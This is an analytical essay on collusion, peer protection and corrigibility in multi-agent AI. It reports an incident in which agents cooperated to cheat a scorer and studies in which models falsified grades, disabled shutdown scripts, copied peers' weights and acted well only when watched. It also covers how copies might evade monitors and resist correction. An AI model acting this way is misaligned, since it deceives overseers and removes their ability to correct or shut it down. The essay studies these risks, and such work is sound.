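Pursuing a high score does not explain why agents helped each other at their own expense. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by the newsletter Platformer, was struck that the AIs did "strange decision-theoretic" things that nobody had trained them to do. OpenAI's account suggests that training played a part. The company trains its models to share work through an official tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to improvised channels. During the same training run, unauthorized communication did not become much more frequent, but it became much more likely to take serious forms, such as sharing data. One researcher told METR that this training might also explain why agents treated requests from their peers as instructions, but METR did not investigate this.

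Peer pressure probably explains how quickly the attack grew and why some agents overrode their own objections. It cannot explain how the cheating began, because the founder was already looking for a way to cheat when it posted its first request for help.

The agents' behavior also depended heavily on their instructions and surroundings. After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model would break into other systems while taking ExploitGym. The tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the system prompt and supporting software used in ChatGPT. Similarly, firmer orders removed most of the drift in the trading experiments by Arike and colleagues. OpenAI's result counts against the idea that the agents had acquired a fixed new purpose, but the same reduction might not have prevented the incident. If it had applied to each of the 700 attackers independently,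 about seven would have remained, and a single agent had found both the credentials and the first way in.

### Halfway to a takeover?

Cotra gave a more alarming assessment in a personal essay published within days of the report. Before the investigation, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and occasionally seen each other's notes. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months, agents will probably be able to set up a lasting group inside an AI company, outside the control of its staff. Such a group could recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and gradually gain control over how the company builds AI.

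Cotra's "50%" is an impression rather than a measurement. Her scenario also requires agents to have a reason to continue after their test, and most of the July agents seem to have been trying only to pass. She acknowledges that they were not trying very hard to hide from people, but thinks they could easily have hidden if they had focused on people instead of the scorer.

However, the agents' projects could outlast the agents. The founder handed its work to another agent before its budget ran out, and agents running on a different model later used keys that earlier agents had left behind. An agent that wanted high scores on future tests, not just its own, would also have a lasting reason to control the scorer. So Cotra's forecast could come true without agents coming to hate people or wanting to rule them, though they would have to become much more patient and secretive than they were in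 July.

### Which kind of turning was it?

The incident most resembles the case in which the copy that trespassed on machine 57 was still trying to finish its task and broke a constraint in its way. The main difference is that cleaning machine 57 would at least have given the company what it wanted, whereas a faked pass would have misled OpenAI about its model.

A few agents came closer to serving someone other than their controller. The agent that resumed its attack after reading GO was following another agent's order, even though this went against its instructions as it understood them. Some of the volunteers gave up their own tasks for the group. But no enemy had captured these agents, and the agents they obeyed were mostly trying to beat the same test.

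The evidence for a lasting change in values is the weakest, partly because nobody has tested for one. The agents may have behaved as they did without any such change. If their persistence, readiness to cheat and habit of cooperating all came from training, replacing them with fresh copies of the same weights would not have solved the problem. The agents that OpenAI started on 7 July were already fresh copies, and the store they used was newly rebuilt.

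## Would copies side with each other against orders?

The agents in the July incident helped one another, but most of them were trying to pass their own tests. Copies sent against a hostile AI could go further by shielding each other from their controller or sparing the AI they were supposed to delete. Whether they would have a reason to depends partly on whether one copy's success also counts as success for the others.

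### Allies and rivals

Suppose two copies, A and B, have drifted from their orders and seized a data centre. They might share a goal, such as keeping a certain program running there, and not care which of them does it. Or each might have a self-regarding goal, such as being the one that controls the data centre. In the table, a copy's payoff is 1 if it gets what it wants and 0 if it doesn't, with A's payoff listed first.

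| Outcome | Shared goal | Self-regarding goals |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the data centre | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B keeps the data centre | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| The controller takes it back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If copies A and B share a goal, A loses nothing if the controller deletes it while B stays hidden, so A has no reason to inform on B. If each copy's goals are about itself, B does better if the controller deletes A and overlooks B. The controller may then be able to play them off against each other.

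But even rivals have a common interest, because both get nothing if the controller wins. If they agreed to toss a coin for the data centre, each could expect half its value on average. A controller can try to exploit rivalry between copies, but can't rely on this working.

The shared-goal column also applies to loyal copies. If all 500 of the company's copies want the infected machines cleaned and the lists respected, a copy that sees another one stray has good reason to report it.

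Copies of one model can work against each other or collude. *When AI agents clash* describes an experiment in which Anthropic put three Claude agents on the same software project with incompatible instructions, and the agents sabotaged one another. But *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) reports that when Anthropic gave groups of Claude agents a private channel, they began colluding "almost immediately".

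### Two copies in separate rooms

Rivals may fail to strike a bargain because each can gain by betraying the other. Suppose A and B have both logged in to forbidden machines, and the controller questions them separately. Each copy can stay silent or report the other, and the controller rewards informers with extra computing time. The payoffs might look like this, again with A's first:

| | B stays silent | B reports A |
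|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A reports B** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stays silent, A gets 3 by reporting and 2 by staying silent. If B reports, A gets 1 by reporting and 0 by staying silent. Reporting is therefore better for A whatever B does, and likewise for B. So both report and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had stayed silent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and here it helps the controller.

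Exact copies might escape the prisoner's dilemma. If A and B have the same weights and the same context, and their choices involve no randomness, they will give the same answer, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each or 1 each. A copy that reasons this way stays silent and can expect its twin to do the same, even though they have never communicated. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

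The argument fits evidential decision theory, under which an agent should make the choice that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Supporters of causal decision theory object that an agent should consider only what its choice causes. A's silence doesn't cause B's silence, and whatever B answers, A would get one more point by reporting.

Defenders of evidential reasoning can reply that two copies that reason this way get 2 points each, while two causal reasoners get 1 each. Some philosophers also deny that the copies' answers are separate events like the barometer and the storm. They argue that if both copies run the same computation, A is in effect choosing the result of that computation wherever it runs. The dispute is still open, but a controller only needs to know how its copies actually reason.

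Copies at work are rarely exact, because their contexts differ. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, extend the argument to agents that are merely similar. Suppose both copies plan to stay silent, and let b be the probability that B would change its mind in the same way if A did. If A switches to reporting, it can expect

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b.

This is less than the 2 points it gets from silence whenever b is greater than 1/2. By this reasoning, silence scores higher as long as the copies are more likely than not to change course together.

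Kundu and colleagues also tested nine models on the prisoner's dilemma. When the models were told nothing about similarity, all except the old GPT-4o defected (the equivalent of reporting) almost every time. The researchers then told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change came before the score reached 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of runs at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores.

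The models that cooperated seemed to do so out of self-interest rather than fellow feeling. In their reasoning, they mostly tried to maximise their own payoff and rarely mentioned the welfare of both players. Some also accepted very poor evidence of similarity. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the researchers said the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses.

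These were abstract games with ten runs per condition, and nobody had ordered the models to defect. A copy whose controller has told it to report the others would also have to weigh its orders. Cooperation also became much harder in games with more than two players. But the reasoning may become more common as models improve. Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Anthropic in which more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

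### Would capable AIs inevitably collude?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that no arrangement of rewards would keep very capable AIs from uniting against people. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a city of sociopaths that a few children nominally rule. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, and the children reward informers from a chest of treasure. The rewards work only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

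Yudkowsky and Soares expect the pressure to collude to peak just before people secure lasting control, for instance by using the AIs to build a superintelligence that serves humanity. At that point, any AI with other aims would be about to lose its last chance to pursue them. Similar pressure could arise in a hunt when the hostile system is almost gone, because copies whose values have secretly drifted would be about to lose a possible ally against their controller.

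They also see a dilemma in using AIs as monitors. A monitor has to be clever enough to recognise the tricks of the AIs it watches, but a monitor that clever may betray people itself. Cutting off communication might not help either, because even models trained separately can already pass each other secret messages. Very capable AIs might also predict each other well enough to know which of them would keep a bargain. People could not predict AIs that well, so they would have trouble making a credible bargain of their own.

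The engineer Eric Drexler disagrees. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he argues that whether AIs collude depends on conditions that designers can choose. His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists six conditions that make collusion harder. The right-hand column below applies them to the company's 500 copies.

| What makes collusion harder, according to Drexler | 500 hunters with the same weights |
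|---|---|
| Many actors have to take part | There are many copies, but they may all decide alike |
| Collusion fails if anyone defects | True of a secret plot, but a copy can spare its target alone |
| The actors have different histories and objectives | Their training is the same and their orders are similar |
| Communication is limited | They need to share what they learn about the enemy |
| Each actor makes single decisions and sees little of the others | They work for days on the same network |
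| The actors don't know one another's circumstances | Each can guess how the others think from how it thinks itself |

Identical copies weaken almost all of these conditions, especially the one about numbers. Suppose a plan involving all 500 copies fails if any one of them reports it. If each copy independently had a 1% chance of reporting, the plan would stay secret less than 1% of the time (0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%). If all 500 made the same decision for the same reason, with the same 1% chance of reporting, it would stay secret 99% of the time, and adding more copies wouldn't change that. As with independent and shared failures, a controller can't tell which case applies by counting copies.

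Drexler also assumes that an actor that won't join a plot may expose it. In July, some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, but none of them told a human. A controller therefore needs copies that report plots as well as copies that refuse to join them.

Limiting communication is harder than it sounds. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes a test with four agents that could all write to the same store of files. Two of the agents each held half of the information needed for a calculation. Nobody told them that the store was shared or asked them to work together, but agents found and used each other's files. A small change in wording could prevent this. Agents running on GPT-6 Astra found their partner's file in 50 of 50 runs when instructed to check the workspace again before submitting, but in only one of 50 without that instruction, because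 they looked only once, at the start.

Drexler's argument is strongest for the systems he had in mind, which answer questions and don't move across networks. He proposes that competing AIs suggest and criticise plans, people choose among them, and specialised agents carry out the chosen plans in small steps. Each system would get only the information it needed, and designers would keep its weights fixed and give it no memory of earlier decisions. A hunter needs memory, freedom to act and contact with other hunters, so it loses much of this protection.

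A controller could still keep some of it by having a different company's model review the hunters' work, with no memory of earlier reviews and no way to message the hunters. Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt that this could work against AIs much smarter than people. Their argument is less decisive for today's models, which may not have a common goal to collude over and often act against each other when their instructions conflict.

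### Orders to shut down a colleague

An AI might also protect another one without planning to seize power. In April 2026, Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at the University of California reported that leading models would disobey orders so that another AI would not be deleted. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, counts seven models, and Cassel and colleagues count eight. Both say that every model did this at least some of the time.

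In each test, a "critic" agent had an ordinary office job, and doing it properly would lead to the shutdown of another agent, its "peer". *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication by other researchers, describes the tests in detail. In one, the critic had to grade a set of financial results. They showed steady losses, so the peer deserved a C, which would trigger its shutdown. In another, the critic could open a settings file and switch off the shutdown mechanism. In a third, the critic had to move recent files off a server that was about to close. The peer's weights were also on the server, but they were too old to qualify. In a fourth, the researchers compared how the critic behaved when it believed people were watching and when it believed they weren't.

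The AI critics gave peer models false grades, disabled the shutdown, and copied the peers' weights to safety. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some critics graded accurately when they thought people were monitoring them and falsified the scores when they thought nobody was. Song told Fortune that the prompts never mentioned protecting a peer.

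The researchers did, however, let the critic read a record of its friendly or hostile past work with the peer, including a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good colleague, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for a bad one. Such scores could lead a model to play the part of a loyal friend. When the other team repeated the experiments with five of the models, the critics graded even the bad peers too favourably, but favoured the good ones more.

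The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The replication's figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter's team also got different results from their published ones when they reran Gemini 3 Flash in the same setup. Google may have changed the model in the meantime.

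In the replication, the researchers also tested whether models were loyal to AIs in particular. They replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade, and kept everything else the same. Across the four models they tried, the critics protected the human about as much as the AI. This is evidence against solidarity among AIs and suggests a more general reluctance to harm a colleague, though the controller still doesn't get an honest grade.

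Potter and colleagues suggested several explanations, including patterns learned from human writing and an aversion to harming other agents. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) quotes one critic of the study, Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, who thought the more robust view was that "models are just doing weird things". A copy that only imitates loyalty can block a shutdown as effectively as a loyal one, so a controller can't ignore the behaviour. But the remedy depends on the motive. If a model is acting out a story about friendship, removing the record of past work might be enough, but it would not be enough for a model that objects to deleting any agent.

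### Refusing openly or obstructing in secret

The models also differed in how they disobeyed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes refused the task openly because they considered it unethical to shut down the peer. A controller who gets a refusal knows the job is not done and can give it to someone else, whereas a false grade looks like finished work.

Training may replace one kind of disobedience with another without reducing the total much. The replication tested Olmo 3, a small open model, at three stages of its training. The combined rate of the four kinds of misbehaviour hardly changed, from 16.3% after the first stage to 15.1% at the end. But copying out the peer's weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A controller who tested only for stolen weights would have thought the training a success. Larger models might not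 follow the same pattern.

Confusion doesn't explain all of the disobedience. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it wrote in its reasoning that it was going against its instructions and gave a justification. More reasoning made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 less likely to protect the peer, but made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to. Letting a copy reason for longer could therefore make it more or less likely to protect a peer, depending on the model.

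A larger study, from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, removed another possible explanation, that models in some earlier shutdown experiments may have resisted only because they had a task to finish. Thilo Hagendorff, the Stuttgart researcher behind the study (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord*, 2026), and his colleagues asked their agents only to explore their surroundings, where the agents could discover that a partner was due for shutdown.

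etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports that agents across 17 models sabotaged the shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% in control runs. Sabotage was more common when more agents were involved and when the shutdown looked more final. It was less common, but still occurred, when it was explicitly banned. The rate also fell when the agent due for shutdown was a stranger rather than a partner.

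Some agents edited the shutdown script or deleted files it needed, and some discussed how to avoid setting off an alert. According to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), which relays a report in the German newspaper Bild, one agent said that shutting down another would be comparable to murder if it destroyed the other's memory or identity. The researchers thought the agents were reproducing behaviour and arguments from their training data, and stressed that this did not mean the agents were conscious.

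Other findings make the headline figure less alarming. Sabotage almost disappeared when the agents had an unrelated task, and it fell considerably across all the models when the setting presented shutdowns as routine. Most working agents have plenty to do, so it is unusual for one to have no task except to explore a setting where the most striking discovery is a partner's coming deletion.

A hunter is an exception, because its job is to shut down another AI. Sabotage rose again in the Stuttgart and Oxford tests when the agents' own task triggered the shutdown. The same would be true of a copy that had to delete a fellow copy that had strayed from its list. Hagendorff said in Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher Hagendorff* in September that alignment had been "extremely successful" for AI models, but not for systems of many agents that set their own goals.

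### A preference for the family

None of this shows whether a model favours copies of itself over other AIs. Cassel and colleagues, who worked in Anthropic's research fellowship programme, tested this directly. They define "welfare regard" as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another being for its own sake. They placed five models in seven work situations and counted how often each model's actions fitted this definition.

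In one situation, a model managed a sub-agent that had received abusive comments on its work, and the model could comfort it or complain on its behalf. In another, a model needed all its places in a queue for computing time, but a second agent could do nothing unless the model gave some up. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most regard for other agents, in 38% of cases on average, while the other four models scored between 27% and 32%. Results differed widely between situations. Grok 4.3, for example, almost never offered comfort but was the most willing to give up its places in the queue.

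Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated members of their own model family better than they treated other models. Grok treated other Grok models worse, and GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 showed no clear difference. Averaged over all the situations, no model's treatment of its own family differed from its treatment of others by more than 13 percentage points.

In a test about sharing resources, Claude's choices seemed to depend more on the other agent's name than on its weights. The researchers sometimes gave the other agent a false label. Claude shared with GPT-5.5 in 51% of runs when it was labeled Opus 4.8, but with the real Opus 4.8 in only 15% when it was labeled GPT-5.5. Claude rarely mentioned the label in its explanations. It usually justified sharing with a supposed Claude as efficient, and refusing a supposed outsider as a way to focus on its own task. A controller who read only these explanations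 would not notice the preference.

Claude's preference was inconsistent. It did not appear when Claude managed a sub-agent or saw a peer struggling with a task. When Claude monitored a conversation between other agents, the situation where favouritism would worry a controller most, the researchers found a preference at first but could not reproduce it.

Cassel and colleagues also do not infer a motive. A model that comforts another might be copying human manners or treating helpfulness as a general rule. A model that shares might assume that the other agent has the same goals. They raise a similar doubt about the July incident, where the agents may have thought of the whole group as themselves, in which case a sacrifice for the others would not have been altruism. The models in the experiments may also have suspected a test, although they said so in fewer than 1% of transcripts.

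Concern for another AI's welfare did not usually lead models to disobey in secret. When researchers asked models to build experiments that might distress another AI, some refused, raised concerns or added safeguards, such as a way for the other AI to leave, but the researchers saw no covert sabotage. The models almost always built the experiments that the researchers considered most valuable for safety. The results may differ from those of the peer-preservation tests because most of these experiments did not involve a threat to delete an AI.

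A model can behave worse under more pressure. Cassel and colleagues cite a study in which other researchers wrote the start of Gemini 3.1 Pro's response, expressing concern about another AI's welfare. Gemini then secretly sabotaged research that would have removed the other AI's ability to withdraw its consent. Because the researchers supplied this concern, the result doesn't show how often Gemini would develop it on its own. A hostile system could try to put similar thoughts into a hunter's context.

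### When the target runs on the same model

Suppose the hostile program on machine 57 runs on the same model as the company's 500 copies. One of the copies finds it and prepares to delete it. The program tells the copy that they are the same model, that it is suffering, and that the copy would want mercy if their positions were reversed.

Each part of this plea has some support in the experiments. Claude shared more with an agent that carried its own family's name. In another test by Cassel and colleagues, Claude almost always stopped its own work to help a peer that expressed severe distress, but kept working when the peer expressed moderate distress or none. When Claude acted as the experimenter, it showed more concern for large models than for small ones, and a system capable of escaping human control would probably be large.

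A hostile system running on an unrelated model could make the same plea, because the plea doesn't have to be true to work. Claude responded to false names, and some of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated because of meaningless similarity scores. A real copy would have an advantage, though, because it has the same weights as its hunters and could test thousands of pleas on itself, then send the one that worked best.

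The hunters would have some defence against such tricks. In one of the queue tests, a Gemini agent sent Kimi a fake system message saying that the simulation was over and telling Kimi to cancel its own jobs. The models generally recognised such messages as coming from the other agent.

The appeal to what the hunter would want in the program's place is weaker than it looks. In the prisoner's dilemma, both copies face the same choice at the same time, so each can treat its own decision as evidence about the other's. Here the hunter can delete the program, but the program can only plead. The hunter gains nothing by sparing the program unless the hunter expects to need mercy later. A hunter that knows its controller will delete it after the hunt might expect to, and might hope that other copies will follow the same rule. But this would matter only to a copy that wanted to survive for its own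 sake, or for a purpose its controller did not share.

The experiments probably exaggerate how much sympathy a hunter would have for a hostile target. The critics protected peers that had bad results but had not attacked anyone. Sparing a system that was shutting down hospitals would do much more harm. Cassel and colleagues found that Claude weighed the consequences of stepping in when, as a monitor, it could stop one agent from abusing another. It always stepped in when doing so left fewer than three other conversations unchecked, and did so less often as the number grew. Models that protect human colleagues as readily as AI ones should also care about the people in the hospitals.

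The opposite may be true of sympathy between the hunters. In the peer-preservation tests, the researchers had to invent a history of good teamwork. Copies that had spent a week clearing machines together would have a real one, and their shared files would be full of records of helping each other. They would also be partners, and the Stuttgart and Oxford agents protected partners more than strangers. A copy might therefore delete the program on machine 57 without hesitation but not report that the copy working beside it had been straying from its list.

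The controller could make this less likely by keeping records of friendship out of the copies' notes and assigning reporting to a model that has never worked with them. It could also make stopping a copy routine from the first day, for example by stopping and restarting copies on a schedule. The Stuttgart and Oxford results suggest that this would help, though the agents in those studies had never seen a partner come back without its memory.

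## Does a stable goal make a copy easier or harder to correct?

Making copies' goals very stable could keep them from sparing a hostile AI or covering for each other. A copy whose goal nothing could change would ignore a plea for mercy, a planted note or another copy's bad example. But the controller may also need to change the goal, because it gave the wrong orders or because training left a defect in every copy. A copy that resists every attempt to change its goal would resist its controller's corrections just as firmly.

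Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* responds to the complaint that researchers worry whichever way an AI behaves: if it resists changes to its values, people can't correct it, and if it doesn't, anyone can turn it evil. The essay argues that researchers have consistently asked for AIs that let people change their values. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but a controller at war with a hostile AI would still have to worry both about being unable to correct its own copies and about the enemy changing their values.

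### Why an agent would defend its goal

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the classic case that a capable AI will protect its goal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, he imagines a robot that cares only about winning at chess and takes whichever action it expects to bring the most wins. Some of its actions can affect its own program, including the part that stores its goal. The robot can foresee that a version of itself with a different goal would act on that goal, and it judges this future by the goal it has now.

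In symbols, let u be the agent's current goal and w a proposed new one. Let π_u and π_w be the best plans for achieving each, and let V_u(π) be how much of u the agent expects from plan π. Then

V_u(π_u) ≥ V_u(π_w),

because π_u is by definition the best plan for u. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of someone trying to make the robot play checkers as well. If the robot expects 1,000 chess wins a year as it is and 500 after the change, it would sacrifice up to 499 wins to prevent the change. The same reasoning applies to a copy whose goal is to clean infected machines. As Soares et al. point out, it applies even if the agent knows that its makers meant to give it a different goal.

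*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when the argument holds. It models agents that can rewrite themselves at any moment and compares three ways such an agent might evaluate its future.

| Agent | Which goal it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee how a rewrite would change its later actions? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
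| Hedonistic | The goal it will have by then | Either | It adopts a goal that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | No | It may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Yes | It keeps its goal and resists correction |

A hedonistic chess program that could edit its own code would give itself the maximum score for every position and stop trying to win. A realistic one would predict that this change would make it lose games. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already reached a similar result for agents that rewrite themselves only when they strictly gain by it. Everitt and colleagues extended it to agents that may also rewrite themselves when they gain nothing.

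Only the realistic agent reliably keeps pursuing the goal its designers specified. Everitt and colleagues say this agent would likely also resist its designers if they had specified the wrong goal and tried to correct it, but they did not model that resistance. Their proof covers only changes that an agent makes to itself.

Even a perfectly rational agent would sometimes accept a new goal. Omohundro expects that a defeated military AI would rather accept a change that preserves part of its goal than be completely destroyed. A hostile AI that cornered one of the company's 500 copies could offer it that bargain. An agent might also add a desire for revenge to its own goal and let its enemies know, to deter them.

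When an AI system has many copies, each one matters less to achieving their shared goal. Omohundro still expects copies to protect themselves, because each is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. His argument also suggests that copies might tolerate losing a few others but resist a correction to the weights they all share, since the correction would leave no copy pursuing the old goal.

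The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people conclude too much from this kind of argument. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he points out that an agent may have many goals, and respect for people's wishes may be one of them. Staying switched on could then serve one goal while harming another, so nobody can predict what the agent will do without knowing how much each goal matters to it.

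Thorstad also reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply.

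Confusion about which instruction took priority fits these results better than Omohundro's argument does. An agent protecting its goal would have no reason to comply once it understood the request. However, the test involved only maths problems, so little was at stake.

### What accepting correction requires

Soares et al. took Omohundro's argument as their starting point and looked for an agent that would have no reason to resist. Their definition of corrigibility has four conditions:

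1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a stop button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. It may therefore create other agents only if they are corrigible too.

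An agent can meet the first three conditions and still fail the fourth. Suppose one of the company's copies leaves a small program on each machine to watch for reinfection. The copy answers questions honestly, reports faults and stops when told to. But if its programs keep running after the stop order, the company has lost control of part of what the copy built.

Small failures of the fourth condition add up over generations. Suppose agents with a working stop mechanism pass it on to 99% of their successors, lineages that lose it never regain it, and all agents create equally many successors. After 100 generations, only about 37% of the newest agents would still have the mechanism (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

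Soares et al. argue against penalising the agent for lying, for blocking the stop button and for building helpers that lack one. They argue that an agent that still stood to gain from deceiving people would search for a method the penalty did not cover. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would prefer an agent that never had a reason to look for such a method.

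### Paying an agent not to care about the stop button

To simplify the problem, Soares et al. study only shutdown, the bluntest form of correction. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press a stop button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has one scoring rule for normal work and another that rewards shutting down after the button is pressed.

The right reward for shutting down is hard to set. Suppose an agent's job is worth 100 points, there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button, and the agent loses 5 points if it jams the button. If shutting down on command earns 20 points, the agent averages 60 by leaving the button alone and gets 95 by jamming it, so it jams it. If shutting down earns 200 points, leaving the button alone averages 150, and the agent can do better by provoking a press, perhaps by doing something alarming. Any reward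 from 90 to 100 points would remove both incentives here. But the fewer points the agent loses by jamming the button or provoking a press, the closer the reward has to be to the 100 points for carrying on.

Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, keeps the two cases equal by compensating the agent for a shutdown. Let N be the score for normal work, S the score for shutting down properly, and a the agent's first action. If someone presses the button, the agent receives S plus a compensation

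f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a],

where E means the expected value. The first term gives the agent what it would have expected to earn if nobody had pressed. The second takes away what it expects to earn from the shutdown. The agent therefore expects E[N | not pressed, a] whether or not anyone presses, and it would not pay even a fraction of a point to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when someone presses, because nothing it does after that affects the compensation.

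The problem arises when the agent builds a helper. Suppose a helper with a stop button would earn 99 points in normal work, and one without it would earn 100 because it is slightly faster. If someone presses the button, the helper without the stop mechanism keeps running and does serious damage, which scores −1,000 under the shutdown rule.

| | Helper with a stop mechanism | Helper without one |
|---|---|---|
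| Normal work, if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score, if someone presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation, if someone presses | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total, if someone presses | 99 | 100 |

The agent builds the helper without a stop mechanism because it expects 100 points from the helper in either case. The compensation cancels the penalty for the damage, however large that penalty is.

Removing the compensation would fix one problem but create another. At a 50% chance of a press, the agent would expect 49.5 points from the first helper and −450 from the second, so it would build the first, which stops. But it would earn 99 points if nobody pressed its own button and nothing if somebody did, so it would have a reason to jam the button.

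The example matches a theorem in the paper. An indifferent agent choosing between two actions takes the one that does better in normal work, no matter how small the advantage or how much worse its effects would be in a shutdown. Soares et al. describe an agent that writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site and would not accept even the slightest delay to make the machinery halt on command. If the company's copies worked this way and each left a program on all 40 of its machines, the company could stop all 500 copies and still have 20,000 programs running.

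Armstrong's version of the technique avoids this failure, but it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles. The paper's version can also make the agent reckless. Suppose the agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build a small arm that presses the stop button whenever the coin lands tails. Heads would then be the only result that left the button unpressed, so the agent would expect 10. A hunter with this flaw might arrange to be shut down if a dangerous attack failed, and then launch the attack.

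Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it treats an order to stop as information about what people want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can defeat this approach. In one of the paper's games, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 points or −50, and only the human knows which value is correct. One AI in ten has a sign error that makes the −50 look like +54, so it takes the risky action and ignores an order to shut down.

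The error loses the human 50 points in 5% of games, an average of 2.5 points per game, which is more than the human can win back in the other games. With a hard-wired stop that the AI cannot overrule, the human averages 0.9 points. But if the AI finds a way around the point where the stop acts, the average becomes negative again. In a fleet of identical copies, every copy would have this error.

### Can an agent trust an exact copy of itself?

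The fourth condition requires an agent to judge the agents it creates. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a logical obstacle to this for an agent that demands proof, even when the agent it creates is an exact copy. They were studying tiling agents, which LessWrong's *Tiling agents* describes as creating similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

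Suppose copy A deletes a file only after proving from a fixed set of axioms that the deletion is safe. A is deciding whether to start copy B, which would follow the same rule with the same axioms. A cannot check each of B's deletions in advance, because B will work on machines A has never encountered. A therefore needs a general guarantee that any deletion B proves safe really is safe. Since B uses A's axioms, A would have to prove that its own proofs are always right.

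Löb's theorem rules this out. It applies to any system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Let □P mean that the system has a proof of statement P. The theorem states that

if the system proves □P → P, then it also proves P.

The system can prove "if I have a proof of P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. A could therefore vouch for B's conclusion about a file only if A could prove that conclusion itself, which would leave little reason to delegate the decision. A could vouch for a copy with weaker axioms, and that copy could vouch for a still weaker one, but each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

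Simple repairs cause new problems. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* reports that, in one logical model, naive approaches either stop an agent from justifying obviously safe rewrites or let it put off an important task forever. In the second case, the agent reasons that it need not act today because its successor will ensure the task gets done, and every successor reasons the same way. The paper also discusses partial solutions. Other researchers have replaced proof with probability, so that an agent needs only well-founded confidence in its copy.

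Demski also explains, in *Understanding Trust*, that an argument for a good property persisting usually relies on other properties of the agent, which must persist too. To show that 100 generations of copies would all obey a stop order, for example, a designer might also have to show that every generation could still recognise the controller's signature and tell when a program it wrote counted as a new agent.

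The obstacle limits what a designer can guarantee about later generations, but it doesn't prevent today's models from making copies, because they act without formal proofs. In July, OpenAI's agents readily handed their work to one another.

### Keeping the task apart from the willingness to stop

The conflict between stability and correction looks less severe if the task goal and the disposition to accept correction are separate. Thorstad describes a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog wants to eat it, but once its owner asks, it prefers to drop it and does. Similarly, a copy could be determined to clean its machines until its controller told it to stop.

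The trading experiments by Menon and colleagues suggest that current models can keep a stable goal and still accept correction. GPT-5.1 kept its assigned goal under pressure from emails and news, but switched to a new one as soon as the researchers edited its instructions. However, both goals came from the model's instructions, not from its training.

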